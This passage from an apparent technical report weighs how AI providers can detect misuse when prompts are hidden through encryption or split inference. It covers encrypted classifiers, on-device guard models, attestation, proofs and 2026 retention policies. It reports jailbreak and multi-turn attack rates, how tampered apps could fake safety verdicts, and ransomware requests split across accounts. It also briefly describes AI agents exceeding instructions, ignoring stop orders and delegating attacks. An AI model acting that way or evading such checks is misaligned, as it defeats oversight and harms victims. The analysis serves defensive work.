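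A simplified example shows how this is possible. Suppose the device wants the toy probe's total for "ransomware" without revealing the activations (2.0, 0.5, 1.5). It adds the secret numbers 40, 17 and 63 to them and sends (42.0, 17.5, 64.5). The server applies the probe's weights and constant:

2 × 42.0 − 17.5 + 64.5 − 2 = 129.

The secret numbers contributed 2 × 40 − 17 + 63 = 126 to this total. The device subtracts 126 and gets the correct total of 3. If it drew the secret numbers from a large enough range, the server can't tell whether the true total is 3 or −2.

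In this example, the device has to know the probe's weights to work out the 126. Real homomorphic encryption doesn't require that, and it can multiply encrypted numbers by each other as well as add them. It has to approximate other functions with sums and products. *HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026), for example, replaces one function in Llama 3 8B with a polynomial of degree 127. Each multiplication uses up part of a limited allowance, and when that runs out, the server has to refresh the encrypted data with a slow operation called bootstrapping.

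Secure multi-party computation divides the data among several servers instead. In the example, one server would get (42.0, 17.5, 64.5) and another would get (−40, −17, −63). Neither list alone reveals the activations, but their sum does. The first server would compute 129 and the second −126, which add up to 3. Addition is easy, but multiplying two hidden numbers, which a language model does constantly, requires the servers to exchange messages. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) puts the overhead at two to three orders of magnitude, or roughly 100 to 1,000 times. The servers must also not collude, since they could recover the prompt by combining their lists.

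### What an encrypted chatbot costs

On 30 November 2026, the company Belfort released Bel-0, a chatbot that runs Llama 3.1 8B on encrypted data. It uses eight Nvidia B200 graphics cards, according to *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026). It starts to answer within five seconds, then produces about two tokens per second, or 1.7 according to Belfort's *Current limitations*. At 1.7 tokens per second, a 300-token answer takes about three minutes, compared with 36 seconds in Cunningham's split system.

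4Nieuws' *Belfort AI* (2026) cites WIRED's estimate that Bel-0 is about 70 times slower than an ordinary language model and costs more than 600 times as much. That is still a large improvement on the slowdown of 10,000 to 100,000 times that *LLM-Redactor* gave in April 2026 for homomorphic encryption on models with more than 100 million parameters.

Much of the cost comes from serving one request at a time. Belfort estimates that it could produce 2,800 tokens per dollar if several users shared a graphics card, which would make a 300-token answer cost about 11 cents. The company plans to offer this in 2027 and is designing later versions for models with 27 and 70 billion parameters. De Poorter, its chief executive, says that by 2029 dedicated hardware should make encrypted AI cheaper than running a model in-house.

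For now, a prompt can be no longer than 128 tokens, and the prompt and answer together can't exceed 513. Bel-0 also keeps no history, so it can't take follow-up questions. To do its calculations, the server needs about 45 gigabytes of additional keys for each user's key. Uploading them at 100 megabits per second would take an hour, though the user would have to do it only once.

The public version avoids this by giving everyone the same secret key. Belfort has published the number that generates the key, so Belfort can read these conversations, and so can anyone who intercepts the encrypted prompts. It advises people to use only test data. Belfort has also run Bel-0 with separate keys for individual testers, and future versions will generate each key on the user's device. Belfort would then have no readable prompts or answers, only the time and size of each request and the network address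 it came from.

### A safety score that the provider can't read

The server can still run a safety classifier on encrypted data. A linear probe, for example, consists mostly of multiplications and additions, the operations homomorphic encryption handles best. But the server can't read the score, because everything it computes is encrypted with the user's key. In the system described in *EncryptedLLM*, which runs GPT-2 on encrypted text, only the client with the secret key can learn the result.

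Min and colleagues found a way for the server to act on a score it can't read. The server computes an encrypted decision g, which is close to 1 if the request seems safe and close to 0 if it seems harmful. It then combines the model's answer Y with a prepared refusal R:

Z = gY + (1 − g)R + ε.

The user gets the answer if g is 1 and the refusal if g is 0. The server does the same calculation in both cases, and the provider never learns which response the user got.

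The last term, ε, is random noise that the server adds to stop the user from recovering a blocked answer. The encrypted calculation is approximate, so g might be 0.01 instead of 0, which would leave a faint trace of the answer mixed into the refusal. Without the noise, the user could recover the forbidden text by looking for the second-largest value at each position. The noise is larger than the trace but too small to obscure the refusal, and it almost disappears when g is close to 1.

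The encrypted classifiers made the same decision as their ordinary versions in 99.7 per cent of cases. They added no delay, because a second graphics card finished the check while the first was still generating the answer. They gave weak protection, though not because of the encryption. Without a classifier, an average of 11.0 per cent of jailbreak attempts produced a harmful answer. Llama Guard, a model that classifies the prompt, reduced this to 7.1 per cent and wrongly refused 1.8 per cent of harmless prompts.

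JBShield, which reads activations much as a probe does, needed far less memory but left the rate at 11.0 per cent. It apparently blocked only attacks that the model would have refused or failed to answer harmfully anyway. All three classifiers that Min and colleagues tested let through more than 98 per cent of attacks that build up over several turns.

Because the server never learns the decision, the provider can't count an account's refusals, close the account or ask anyone to investigate, but the attacker sees each refusal and can try again. If every attempt had an independent 7.1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have about a 77 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but an attacker who learns from each refusal might do better.

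The provider could learn the score only if the device decrypted it and sent it back. A user who wanted to hide misuse could change the app so that it always reports a low score. The provider could require a cryptographic proof that the device decrypted the score correctly, which would add some overhead.

Honest users would also need protection from the provider. The device can't distinguish an encrypted safety score from an encrypted part of the prompt, so a dishonest provider could use the decryption step to read the text. Belfort acknowledges that Bel-0 gives users no proof that the server ran the computation they asked for. Restricting the device's reply to a single yes or no would limit what the provider could learn from each request, but the provider could still secretly replace the question about malware with one about the user's politics.

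With multi-party computation, the provider could learn the score without the user's device decrypting it. The provider and another company would each hold a share of the prompt and compute a share of the score. The other company would then send the provider only its share of the score. In the toy example, the provider would have 129, receive −126 and learn that the total was 3. The user would have to trust the other company never to give the provider its share of the prompt.

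## Safety checks that run on the device

A prompt starts out on the device as ordinary text, no matter how well the device hides it from the cloud. The provider's app could run a small guard model on that text before the first layers turn it into activations. If the guard model flagged the request for hospital ransomware, the app could refuse it immediately. Or the app could send the activations along with the guard model's verdict, such as a category and a score, and let the cloud decide what to do. In a three-part split, the guard model could also check the answer, since the device has that text too.

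A safety check on the device is more useful to the provider if it reports its verdict than if it silently refuses the prompt, because a silent refusal leaves the provider with no record and lets the user try again. If the provider has the weights of the device's layers, it could also use the verdicts to choose which prompts to reconstruct. The flagged prompts would then no longer be private, and the provider would have to tell its users so.

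### Small guard models

In *LiteLMGuard*, Nakka, Dani and colleagues (2025) timed a guard model with 15 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as a single layer of Mistral 7B. It averaged about 135 milliseconds per prompt on a OnePlus 12, a Pixel 8 and a Samsung S21. Cunningham's split system takes nearly as long to produce one token, so a user would hardly notice the delay.

The guard model classified 94 per cent of the test prompts correctly, including some that used known jailbreaks. But all of those prompts were harmful, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model would stop an innocent user. On the researchers' own dataset, which also contains harmless prompts, it caught 98.4 per cent of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 2.9 per cent of the harmless ones. At those rates, a service with 100 cases of misuse among a million daily requests would get about 98 correct alarms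 and 29,000 false ones each day.

False alarms are also the main difficulty in judging the small models in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026). The models were trained on roughly 97,000 prompts to imitate Llama Guard 3, a guard model with 8 billion parameters. One of them needs about 24 milliseconds per request on an ordinary computer processor. Another flagged 3.8 per cent of harmless prompts, compared with 4.8 per cent for Llama Guard, but the test included only 600 harmless prompts, so the difference is about six prompts. Many of these were chosen to look harmful, so the rate on everyday requests would probably be lower. The small models did about as well as Llama Guard on adversarial text but worse on a set of plainly worded prompts.

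Somewhat larger guard models also fit on a phone. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024), from Meta, describes a model that takes up 440 megabytes and needs up to 2.5 seconds to begin its verdict on an Android phone's processor. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that the average score of a model with 0.3 billion parameters came within 1.4 points of the best of several guard models 10 to 40 times its size. Such averages can hide large differences between tasks. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested six published guard models on jailbreaks from several sources, including obfuscated ones, and concluded that the models are unreliable across tasks without further training.

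A guard model small enough for a phone is also less capable than the model it protects. A harmful request hidden in a riddle or cipher that only the large model can solve would pass the check and still get an answer. A probe in the cloud reads the large model's activations, so a provider would want to keep the probe even if every phone ran a guard model.

### Why the provider can't rely on the verdict

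Nakka and colleagues designed their guard model for people who have unknowingly downloaded a compromised model and who don't alter the app. A provider also has to consider users who do alter it. Because users control the device, the provider can't assume that the guard model ran, that it ran on the real prompt, or that the activations came from any text at all. Altered device software can weaken any form of detection that depends on the device.

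The provider can check the verdict against its own probe and, in a two-part split, its output classifier, with almost no extra computation. If a phone keeps reporting that its requests are safe while the answers contain malware, either the guard model is making mistakes or someone has changed the app. The comparison can't show which, and it doesn't help with misuse that the provider's own detectors miss.

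### Attesting the app

Phone makers already offer a way to check that an app is genuine. Attestation is a hardware-backed statement of which software a machine is running. Apple calls its service App Attest and gives the example of a modified app that submits falsified quiz results, which is much like an app that submits a false safety verdict. For a split model, the check would work as follows:

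1. The app asks the phone to create a signing key, whose secret half stays in the phone's secure hardware.
2. The provider's server sends the app a random number, so that nobody can pass off an old reply as a new one.
3. The phone contacts a service run by Apple, which checks the device, its operating system and the app, then vouches for the key.
4. The provider's server checks Apple's certificate and the random number, and accepts the key.
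5. The app signs each later message, including the activations and the verdict, and a counter goes up with every signature.

On Android, a provider can ask Google for a similar judgement. Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* says the service checks that the app is genuine, was installed by Google Play, and is running on a genuine, certified device. The provider can instead check a list of facts about the phone that the phone's hardware has signed. A-SIT Plus, an Austrian security company, advises accepting a phone only if its operating system is unmodified and has recent security updates. It also advises rejecting statements that come from software alone, because they can't be trusted on a phone whose owner has taken full control of it.

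If all the checks succeed, the provider has good evidence that its own app is running on an unmodified phone. That would settle most questions about the verdict, because the provider wrote the app to run the guard model and the first layers on the same text.

Attestation takes little computing time, but it makes the provider dependent on other companies. A-SIT Plus says that an iPhone needs an internet connection to reach Apple's service, which limits how many requests it accepts. Google's service is a problem for people who use versions of Android without Google's software. BMI, Germany's interior ministry, says in its guidance that facts signed by the phone's hardware could cover those people too. A-SIT Plus' *Data Protection and Privacy in Mobile Attestation* adds that this approach is better for privacy.

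Attestation can't rule out a security flaw in the operating system that nobody has fixed yet. Requiring recent updates reduces that risk but shuts out customers whose phones no longer get them. Attestation also doesn't make the guard model more accurate.

Secure hardware could in principle protect the calculation as well as the signing key. Every Apple device has a secure element, a separate component for keys and signatures, but these aren't meant to run language models, so the phone would need a protected area of its main processor with enough memory. A guard model with 15 million parameters might fit there, but two layers of Mistral 7B take up nearly 900 megabytes at two bytes per number. If only the guard model ran in the protected area, the hardware could show that the model had approved some text, but not that the activations came from that text.

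### Proving the calculation

A cryptographic proof would be convincing even if the user had full control of the phone. Let x be the tokens of the prompt, E(x) their embeddings and G the guard model. The device would prove that it knows some x for which

hₖ = F_C(E(x)) and G(x) = safe.

A zero-knowledge proof can establish this without revealing x. Because the same x appears in both parts, the device couldn't give the guard model one text and the layers another. The guard model could still misclassify x, so a disguised request that it misses would come with a valid proof.

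According to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025), the roles are usually reversed, with the company using its own servers to prove to customers that it ran the model it promised. These proofs take a lot of computation. *zkComposer* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkGPT, on a machine with 192 processor cores and 755 gigabytes of memory. Proving 64 tokens took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long as generating them.

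Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that, for language models with around 30 billion parameters, producing a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. One large graphics card needs 92.5 seconds to produce a proof for a 64-layer model and 4,096 tokens. The device in a split system would only have to prove its own layers, and *NanoZK* (2026) shows how to prove each layer separately. If Sable's time divides evenly between layers, proving two layers would take about 3 seconds on that card.

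A phone has a small fraction of that card's power, and Sable also uses up to 188 gigabytes of ordinary memory when proving a whole model. Its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, so they could leak information about the prompt. Solberg describes a rival system from Anthropic, FlashProve, whose proofs hide the model's weights, but it needs about 260 gigabytes of memory. Both systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary rounding can differ between chips. A provider would have to convert the device's layers the same way and check that the model still worked well.

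Proofs made on phones are at a much earlier stage. *Bionetta* (2025) counts a system as suitable for phones if it can prove a small image-recognition network, which takes a 28-by-28-pixel picture as input, in under 30 seconds with up to 3 gigabytes of memory. Bionetta meets that standard partly by requiring the weights to be public. That might be acceptable for layers the provider has already put on every customer's phone, but even one layer of a language model is far larger than the networks Bionetta is built for.

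### Spot checks

The provider could save most of this work by checking only a sample. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the machine doing the calculation first sends a commitment, a short code that fixes every intermediate number. The checker then picks a path through the network. The machine reveals the numbers along that path, and the checker confirms that they follow from one another.

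For a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, making the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and checking the numbers took 12.4 milliseconds, while a full cryptographic proof with an earlier system took 388 seconds. The commitment gives a weaker guarantee than the full proof, because it depends on a false calculation being noticeably different from the true one along the path. In a split system, the revealed numbers would also leak some information about the prompt. This matters mainly if the user has private layers, since a provider with the device's weights could reconstruct the prompt anyway. But if the layers are private, the provider couldn't check the numbers.

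Nobody appears to have tested a way to check that the activations a cloud receives match some sequence of tokens. A provider with the device's weights could do this by reconstructing a random sample of prompts from their activations, at about 7 cents each, and checking each reconstruction against those activations. It could then run the guard model on the reconstructed text to see whether the phone reported the right verdict.

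Asking the app for the text of a few past requests chosen at random would take less computation, because the provider would need only one pass through the device's layers to check each one. Either way, the provider would read some innocent people's prompts and would have to say so in its privacy policy.

Sampling catches people who cheat often. If the provider checks a fraction q of requests, and a user sends n requests with false activations or verdicts, the chance of checking at least one of them is

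1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q = 0.001, a user who sends 20 such requests has a 2 per cent chance of being checked, and the chance reaches 50 per cent at about 690 requests. Someone who needs only one ransomware program would probably not be caught. A mismatch also wouldn't prove dishonesty, since the search may have failed to find the right text.

### Apple's plan to scan photos

In 2021, Apple tried to introduce a safety check that would run on its customers' iPhones and look for known images of child sexual abuse in photos about to be uploaded to iCloud, its storage service. This approach is called client-side scanning. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes the design in detail and argues that it was unsafe despite Apple's efforts.

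Under Apple's plan, the phone would have computed a fingerprint of each photo and compared it with a list of fingerprints of known abuse images. Apple would have added a fingerprint to the list only if two child-protection organisations in different countries had both supplied it. The phone couldn't have determined whether a photo matched, and cryptography would have hidden matches from Apple until an account had about 30. Apple's servers would then have received small versions of the matching photos and checked them using a second, secret fingerprint. An employee would have looked at these small versions before Apple reported anyone.

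Within about two weeks, outsiders had worked out the fingerprinting method from software already on iPhones. Others then produced harmless images whose fingerprints matched those of other pictures. Apple's later checks would have filtered out many such false matches, but Abelson and colleagues had broader objections. Unlike antivirus software, which scans files for the owner's benefit, this system would work against the owner. Only Apple's policy limited it to one type of image, and a government could press the company to add others or lower the threshold. Outsiders could not check which images the system searched for, because those images are illegal to possess.

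They also worried about scanning text. Europol, the EU's police agency, searched messages for some 5,000 words related to drugs and guns. They argued that using such a list on everyone's phones would flag many hunters, gun collectors and writers. Even if a scanner were wrong about only one message in a thousand, staff would have to review millions.

Apple paused the plan a month after announcing it. In December 2022, EFF, a digital-rights group that had delivered a petition with more than 60,000 signatures, reported that Apple had dropped the plan. Apple gave its reasons in an August 2023 letter, which Pitz reprinted in *Apple begründet Aus für automatischen Foto-Scan*. The company said it had found no practical way to scan photos without endangering users' privacy and security, and it feared pressure to search for political or religious material. Apple kept a different on-device check, which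 warns children about nude images and sends nothing to the company.

The most detailed defence came from Levy and Robinson (2022), two technical directors at British security agencies, whose *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* answered three of the objections. They argued that false matches would do little harm because several people would check a case before it reached the police. They also argued that child-protection groups around the world could maintain one list, with cryptographic guarantees and private audits, to prevent a government from adding other images. They conceded that offenders who exchange images with each other would probably use altered apps, but they expected a child whom an adult was grooming to have an ordinary app, which could warn the child and suggest reporting the conversation.

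According to IWF's *Encryption Vs. Privacy* (2022), Hany Farid, an expert on image analysis, also called on companies to do more. In *Chat Control or Child Protection?* (2022), Anderson welcomed Levy and Robinson's paper for widening the debate but still criticized British and European proposals that he thought would let the authorities undermine encryption.

By the start of December 2026, EU negotiators had provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted messages from their planned law on message scanning, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). They still disagreed about how far companies could go in scanning other messages voluntarily. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) publicised an open letter from nearly 600 scientists against indiscriminate scanning.

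### From photos to prompts

The objection that scanning invades a private space applies less to AI prompts than to photos. Apple's plan would have added a search of customers' own photo libraries where none existed, but a prompt is a request to a company that may already check its text on its servers. A split model with a guard model on the phone gives the company less information than those server checks do. The objection is stronger if the assistant reads emails and files on the phone, because the guard model would then scan them too and could flag users for text that someone else had sent them.

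The risk that the check will spread to other subjects applies fully to guard models, but Levy and Robinson's remedy doesn't, because a guard model has no list of known items that anyone could audit. An update could make it flag political organising, and its weights would look much the same as before. Researchers could at least test a guard model on their own phones with thousands of prompts, which they can't easily do with one on a company's servers, but potential attackers could study it the same way.

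Mistakes are also harder to correct. An Apple employee could look at a matching photo, but a reviewer who receives only a verdict, without the text, can't check it. Levy and Robinson themselves dismissed tips to the police that amount to "Our AI says Person X is probably involved in something dodgy". Apple's threshold of 30 matches would filter out many false alarms, but at the rate in Nakka and colleagues' dataset, a user with 1,000 harmless prompts would trigger about 29. The threshold would also miss someone who needs only one answer.

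Levy and Robinson's best argument was that a potential victim has no reason to alter the app. This applies to a child's account or to an adult who asks about self-harm and might accept a warning. It doesn't apply in the ransomware case, where the only phone is the attacker's and the hospital's staff have no app that could warn them.

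## Logs and misuse spread over many sessions

A guard model on the phone or a probe in the cloud usually checks one exchange at a time, so a provider also needs records to catch misuse spread over many. A split service can still log a lot, including activations, but storing activations may be little different from storing the prompts. For a similar problem with ordinary cloud models, OpenAI and Anthropic both designed systems in 2026 that leave the stored text under the customer's control, and with split inference the customer already has the text.

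### Misuse that single requests don't reveal

At a press briefing in August 2026, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. She said that seeing the two together might help OpenAI detect a cyberattack, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. A security employee could easily ask either question for good reasons.

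OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) lists other patterns, including repeated probing of the safeguards and coordination across accounts. Two hundred refused requests from one account in an hour are suspicious even if each was a borderline case. In a coordinated case, one account might ask for a program that encrypts files quickly, a second for a way to find every shared drive on a network, and a third for a firm but polite payment demand. Someone would have to connect the accounts to see that the requests were part of a plan to hold a hospital to ransom.

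The user isn't always responsible for misuse. Anthropic says some of the misuse it has seen involved login details stolen from business customers, and a thief's requests may look ordinary one at a time. AI agents can also exceed their instructions, for example by continuing after being told to stop. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

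Records also make weak detectors more useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe flags 30 per cent of the requests in a divided-up attack and 1 per cent of harmless requests, and that everyone sends ten requests a week. If each request has a chance q of raising a flag, the chance of at least m flags in n requests is

Σ C(n, j) qʲ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ, added up from j = m to j = n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j requests out of n. An attacker has a 62 per cent chance of collecting three or more flags in the week, compared with 0.011 per cent for an ordinary user. Among 100,000 users, ten of them attackers, the provider would find about six attackers and wrongly suspect eleven other people. If it investigated everyone with a single flag, it would find nearly all the attackers but also suspect about 9,600 innocent users.

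In practice, false alarms are spread less evenly. Google's Gemini probe flagged 6.7 per cent of harmless security questions, and at that rate 1,000 security professionals would add about 25 false suspects to the eleven. A provider would do better to compare these users with each other than with the general public.

### What a split service can log

The table assumes that the provider runs the cloud's layers and bills the customer itself.

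| Record | Two-part split | Three-part split |
|---|---|---|
| Account, payment details, network address and time | Yes | Yes |
| Number of tokens in the prompt and answer | Yes | Yes |
| Probe scores | Yes | Yes |
| Activations | Yes | Yes |
| Answer text | Yes | Only if the provider reconstructs it |
| Prompt text | Only if the provider inverts the activations | Only if the provider inverts the activations |

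Splitting the model does not hide the data in the first two rows, which is probably most useful against stolen credentials. If a law firm's account suddenly sends thousands of requests at three in the morning from a country where the firm has no office, the provider can suspend the account without reading the requests. A shared payment card can also link accounts that appear unrelated, though a careful attacker would use different cards.

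Token counts may help detect repeated probing. Refusals tend to be short, so an attacker who tries hundreds of versions of one request might get many short answers in a row and then a long one. But a business that uses the model to sort customer complaints could also get hundreds of short answers and an occasional long one, so the pattern is a better reason to investigate an account than to close it.

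Probe scores take up almost no space, so the provider could keep them long after it had deleted everything else. But it couldn't then reassess an old request with a better probe.

In a two-part split, the stored answers are the most valuable record. An attacker who collected pieces of ransomware over a week would leave the encryption program, the search for shared drives and the payment demand in the provider's log. A guard model that processed these answers together would have a good chance of detecting that they belong together. It would be less reliable with answers that make sense only alongside the prompts.

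### Storing activations

English text averages about four characters per token, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens takes up about 4 kilobytes. Its activations in Mistral 7B take up 8 kilobytes per token, or about 8 megabytes in total, which is 2,000 times as much as the text. A service that received a million such prompts a day would collect 120 gigabytes of text in 30 days, or 240 terabytes of activations. If storage cost two cents per gigabyte per month, the provider would pay $2.40 a month for the text and $4,800 for the activations. Models with wider layers would need proportionally more storage for their activations.

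That is affordable for a company with a million prompts a day, and much cheaper than inverting everything. The provider could store all the activations and invert only those from accounts that looked suspicious from its other records. Inverting 300 short prompts from such an account with Fan and Wang's method would cost about $21, at 7 cents each. If the prompts were 1,000 tokens long, the total would be about $200, because each would take more than an hour on one graphics card at the rate Fan and Wang measured.

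The provider should therefore treat stored activations as stored prompts whenever it also has the weights of the device's layers. If it promised customers zero data retention but kept their activations, it would in practice still have their prompts. A court could presumably order it to hand over the activations or the text it can recover from them. Anyone who stole the log could recover the text too, because the device's layers come with the app and an ordinary customer's copy is enough to invert the activations.

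Stored activations are harder to use after the model is updated. Inverting them requires the exact weights that produced them, so the provider would have to keep every past version of the device's layers. A probe trained on the current model might misjudge activations from an older version, and the provider couldn't reliably compare requests sent before and after an update.

A provider could store much less and still find patterns. The MLPM detector, for example, classifies prompts from the last token's activations alone. If the provider kept only that token's activations from one of the cloud's middle layers, a million prompts would take 8 gigabytes instead of 8 terabytes. The provider could then group similar requests from different accounts and run newly trained probes on old traffic.

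This smaller record would also protect customers better, since there is no known efficient way to recover a whole prompt from its last row. It still wouldn't be anonymous, because different prompts give different last rows, according to Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem. Someone who suspected that a law firm had pasted in a particular contract could run the contract through the model and look for a match. No one has tested whether such records are good enough to catch attacks split across many sessions.

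### The dispute over retention in 2026

Anthropic's 30-day storage rule for business customers took effect on 9 June 2026, with the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company's consumer services already stored conversations. Anthropic said its staff could not read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers could read them in limited circumstances, such as after an automated system flagged something, and a tamper-proof log would record each access. The company would delete the conversations after 30 days unless its systems had flagged them or the law required it to keep them.

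The first version of the policy operated only briefly on Amazon's Bedrock service. Three days after the launch, Anthropic asked Amazon to withdraw both models because of a US export control directive (InfoQ, 2026). Companies that had enabled data sharing to use the new models then had to restore their old settings if they wanted zero retention again. Fable 5 is now generally available again.

Anthropic defended the policy in an August risk report, saying it expected the rule to be unpopular and that the rule could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. Days later, on 19 August, its competitor OpenAI previewed a different approach, Private Safety Processing, which would look for patterns across related interactions while customers kept zero data retention. The Next Web cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft and Databricks were among the first testers.

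Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, thought the companies disagreed mainly about evidence. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), he says Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. He also points out that no system can detect behaviour over time without storing something about the past. Both companies' designs store the full text, and their "zero retention" means that the provider doesn't hold a copy it can read.

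The difference soon narrowed. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) cites a Reuters report from 20 August that Anthropic planned to let customers keep the required records in their own cloud accounts. Popular AI objected that this wouldn't restore zero retention, because the customer would still have to make the copy. On 1 September, Anthropic announced the arrangement as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers, including large US banks. Many of these customers had rules about who may read privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and wanted their own staff to review anything the system flagged.

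*Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Anthropic's system was in public beta by late November. It works with Claude bought directly from Anthropic or through Amazon or Google, and Anthropic says support for Microsoft's service will follow. Until the system reaches them, eligible customers can use Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, real-time classifiers still check this traffic, and the company can withdraw the exemption, including in response to misuse. For those customers, Anthropic is temporarily going without the cross-session analysis it had called essential, presumably because it considers a vetted bank a smaller risk than an unknown buyer.

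OpenAI's progress is harder to follow. It had planned to start the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September, but the paper does not appear to be public. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, says OpenAI launched a wider privacy programme, Private Intelligence, at a company event on 29 September. The Chinese news report *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (凤凰网, 2026) says OpenAI's product page lists Private Safety Processing as one of the programme's two parts. The other, Private Inference, isolates customer data while the model runs, and OpenAI began testing it with a few customers in November. It is unclear how many customers use Private Safety Processing.

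### Where the text, keys and alarms go

| | Anthropic's 30-day storage | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | With Anthropic or, on Amazon's and Google's services, with the host | In the customer's own systems, or on OpenAI's servers in an option under development | In the customer's own cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic or the host; eligible customers can use their own | The customer | The customer |
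| What the AI company's staff receive | The text, if they have approval to review it | The type and severity of the suspected misuse | No text |
| Who investigates | Anthropic's reviewers, or Amazon's on Bedrock | The customer, while OpenAI decides whether to act against the account | The customer |

OpenAI's system sends the full alert to the customer and only its category and severity to OpenAI. OpenAI can act on that information, for instance by suspending the account, without reading the conversation. A customer who thinks the alert is wrong can appeal and may choose to send OpenAI the relevant text. This could work well for a hospital whose security team triggered an alert while studying ransomware, but a customer whose contracts forbid sharing the text would have less evidence to support an appeal.

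Anthropic's system produces what the company calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team collects it from cloud storage or receives it through its usual monitoring software, then looks up the conversations in its own records. Anthropic's announcement says the flags go directly to the customer and doesn't mention a copy for Anthropic. It also doesn't describe an appeal process, since the customer's own staff confirm or dismiss each flag. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* observes that the customer now has to find people to do that work.

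On Bedrock and on Google's service, the cloud company operates the safeguards instead of Anthropic, so it does some of the monitoring that Anthropic would otherwise do. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that for customers outside the programme who use Fable 5 or 5.1, Amazon stores all traffic for up to 30 days, and that its staff may review what its classifiers flag. For OpenAI's commercial models, Amazon keeps only the flagged traffic. This takes less storage and is more private, but it would lose any harmless-looking pieces of a divided-up attack that no classifier had flagged.

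Help Net Security also notes that Anthropic doesn't disclose how much past traffic its system examines at once. This matters when an attacker spreads requests over time. If someone asks for one piece of a program each week for ten weeks, a 30-day window never contains more than five pieces. The provider could partly compensate by keeping scores or alarms longer than it keeps the text.

Customer-held keys protect the stored copy, but the safety software has to decrypt the text to analyse it. The customer therefore has to trust that the software sends out only what the company has promised, and that the company keeps its staff away from the machines running it. Gogia thinks such a system is entirely feasible and expects the difficulty to be in verifying it. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a conference talk by OpenAI engineer Tetali, lists appeals, security incidents and software updates among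 the open problems.

### The same designs on a split service

Split inference seems to suit these systems because the customer already has the text. A bank's devices could save each prompt to the bank's own cloud account, and safety software could search the account and report any alarms. Split inference would keep the prompts private while the model ran, and the bank's own keys would keep them private afterwards.

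On an ordinary cloud service, the text passes through the provider's servers, so the provider can log exactly what the model received. On a split service, only the device has the prompt, so the device has to write the log. A dishonest customer could leave out a request for ransomware or replace it with a request for a cake recipe.

A provider with the device's weights could check for this without inverting any activations. It could keep the activations for a few randomly chosen tokens of each prompt, run the logged text through its own copy of the device's layers, and compare the results. The activations for three tokens would take 24 kilobytes per prompt. A hash of all the activations would be much smaller, but phones with different chips round numbers differently, and even the slightest difference would change the hash.

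This comparison would almost certainly detect the replacement of the whole prompt, but it might miss a change to one word. A change near the end leaves all the earlier rows unchanged, and a change near the beginning may affect later rows only slightly. If the provider had kept all the activations, it could check more tokens in suspicious cases. The provider couldn't make the comparison at all if the customer had private layers.

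Where the safety software runs would also matter more than on an ordinary service. If it ran on the provider's machines, it would decrypt the prompts there, and the customer would gain little by hiding them from the model's servers. If it ran in the customer's own cloud account, the text could stay there, but a dishonest customer could study the software and test attacks until one raised no alarm.

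Both companies' systems work best when the customer is not the suspect. A bank wants to know if an employee is misusing its account, a thief has its password, or an AI agent has broken into a database, so it has good reason to keep an honest log and investigate alarms. If the customer is a front company for criminals, they can learn which requests to avoid from an alarm sent only to the customer. OpenAI's signal is more useful in that case because OpenAI can close the account, although the customer also gets the alert.

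On a personal phone, the customer and the user are usually the same person. OpenAI's system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, and Anthropic built its system for organisations. A consumer app that split its model couldn't simply copy either design, because the person asking for ransomware would control the log and receive the alarm. The provider would have to rely on records on its own servers, which the user can't edit. These are the account details, token counts, probe scores, activations and, in a two-part split, the answers.

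Customer-held logs also make it harder to link requests from different customers. Suppose the three accounts that asked for parts of the ransomware belonged to three different companies. Software that searched each company's log separately might find nothing in any of them. OpenAI could compare the signals it receives, but only if each company's traffic had triggered an alarm. A split provider that kept last-token activations could compare requests across all its customers. This would catch more misuse, but the provider would have to tell those customers what it was keeping.

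### What the law requires

US law requires a company to report apparent child sexual abuse material only once it has actual knowledge of it, and then to preserve what it reports for a year. The law doesn't require companies to search for the material. A company that held only an image's activations, and had never reconstructed the image, would presumably lack that knowledge. It is less clear whether a probe's alarm would count as actual knowledge, and a company that received many alarms and deliberately looked no further would be taking a legal risk.

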